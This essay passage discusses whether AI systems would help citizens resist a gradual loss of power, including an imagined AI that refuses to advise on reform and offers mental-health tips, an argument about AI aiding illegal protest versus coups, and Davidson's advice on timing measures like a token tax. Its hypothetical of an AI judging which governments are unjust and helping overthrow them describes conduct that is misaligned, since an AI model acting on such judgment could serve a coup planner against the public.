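A critic in the online debate also expected AI to help, because people could ask it which forms of government would take away their power and then avoid those. Kulveit replied with an imagined conversation in which someone asks a wise, harmless AI whether people are losing power. The AI politely confirms that they are and says that preventing this would take a massive reform of government. It says it can't advise on how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching, and it offers some advice on mental health instead.

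This is a good reply only if legal reform is no longer possible. A law-abiding AI could still help citizens draft a bill, sue a ministry or run an election campaign. But some important reforms have involved breaking the law. In 1930, Indians protested against British rule by illegally making their own salt, and many of the black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 were arrested. Both movements managed without AI, but their opponents had none either. If AI could help the police predict protests but not help the protesters, this kind of reform would become harder.

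Allowing AI to help with illegal resistance would create a different danger, because an AI that refuses to break the law is also an obstacle to a coup. An AI willing to help overthrow unjust governments would have to decide which ones were unjust, and a general planning a coup would describe the current government to it as unjust.

Davidson's advice suits some measures better than others. A parliament can reasonably wait before it sets the rate of a token tax, because nobody knows yet how much revenue the tax will have to replace. But measuring how often governments act against an AI's advice has to start early, since later figures will mean little without earlier ones for comparison. Ministries also have to keep reserve staff from the start, because a ministry can decide in ten years whether it still needs 100 clerks only if it hasn't already let them go.
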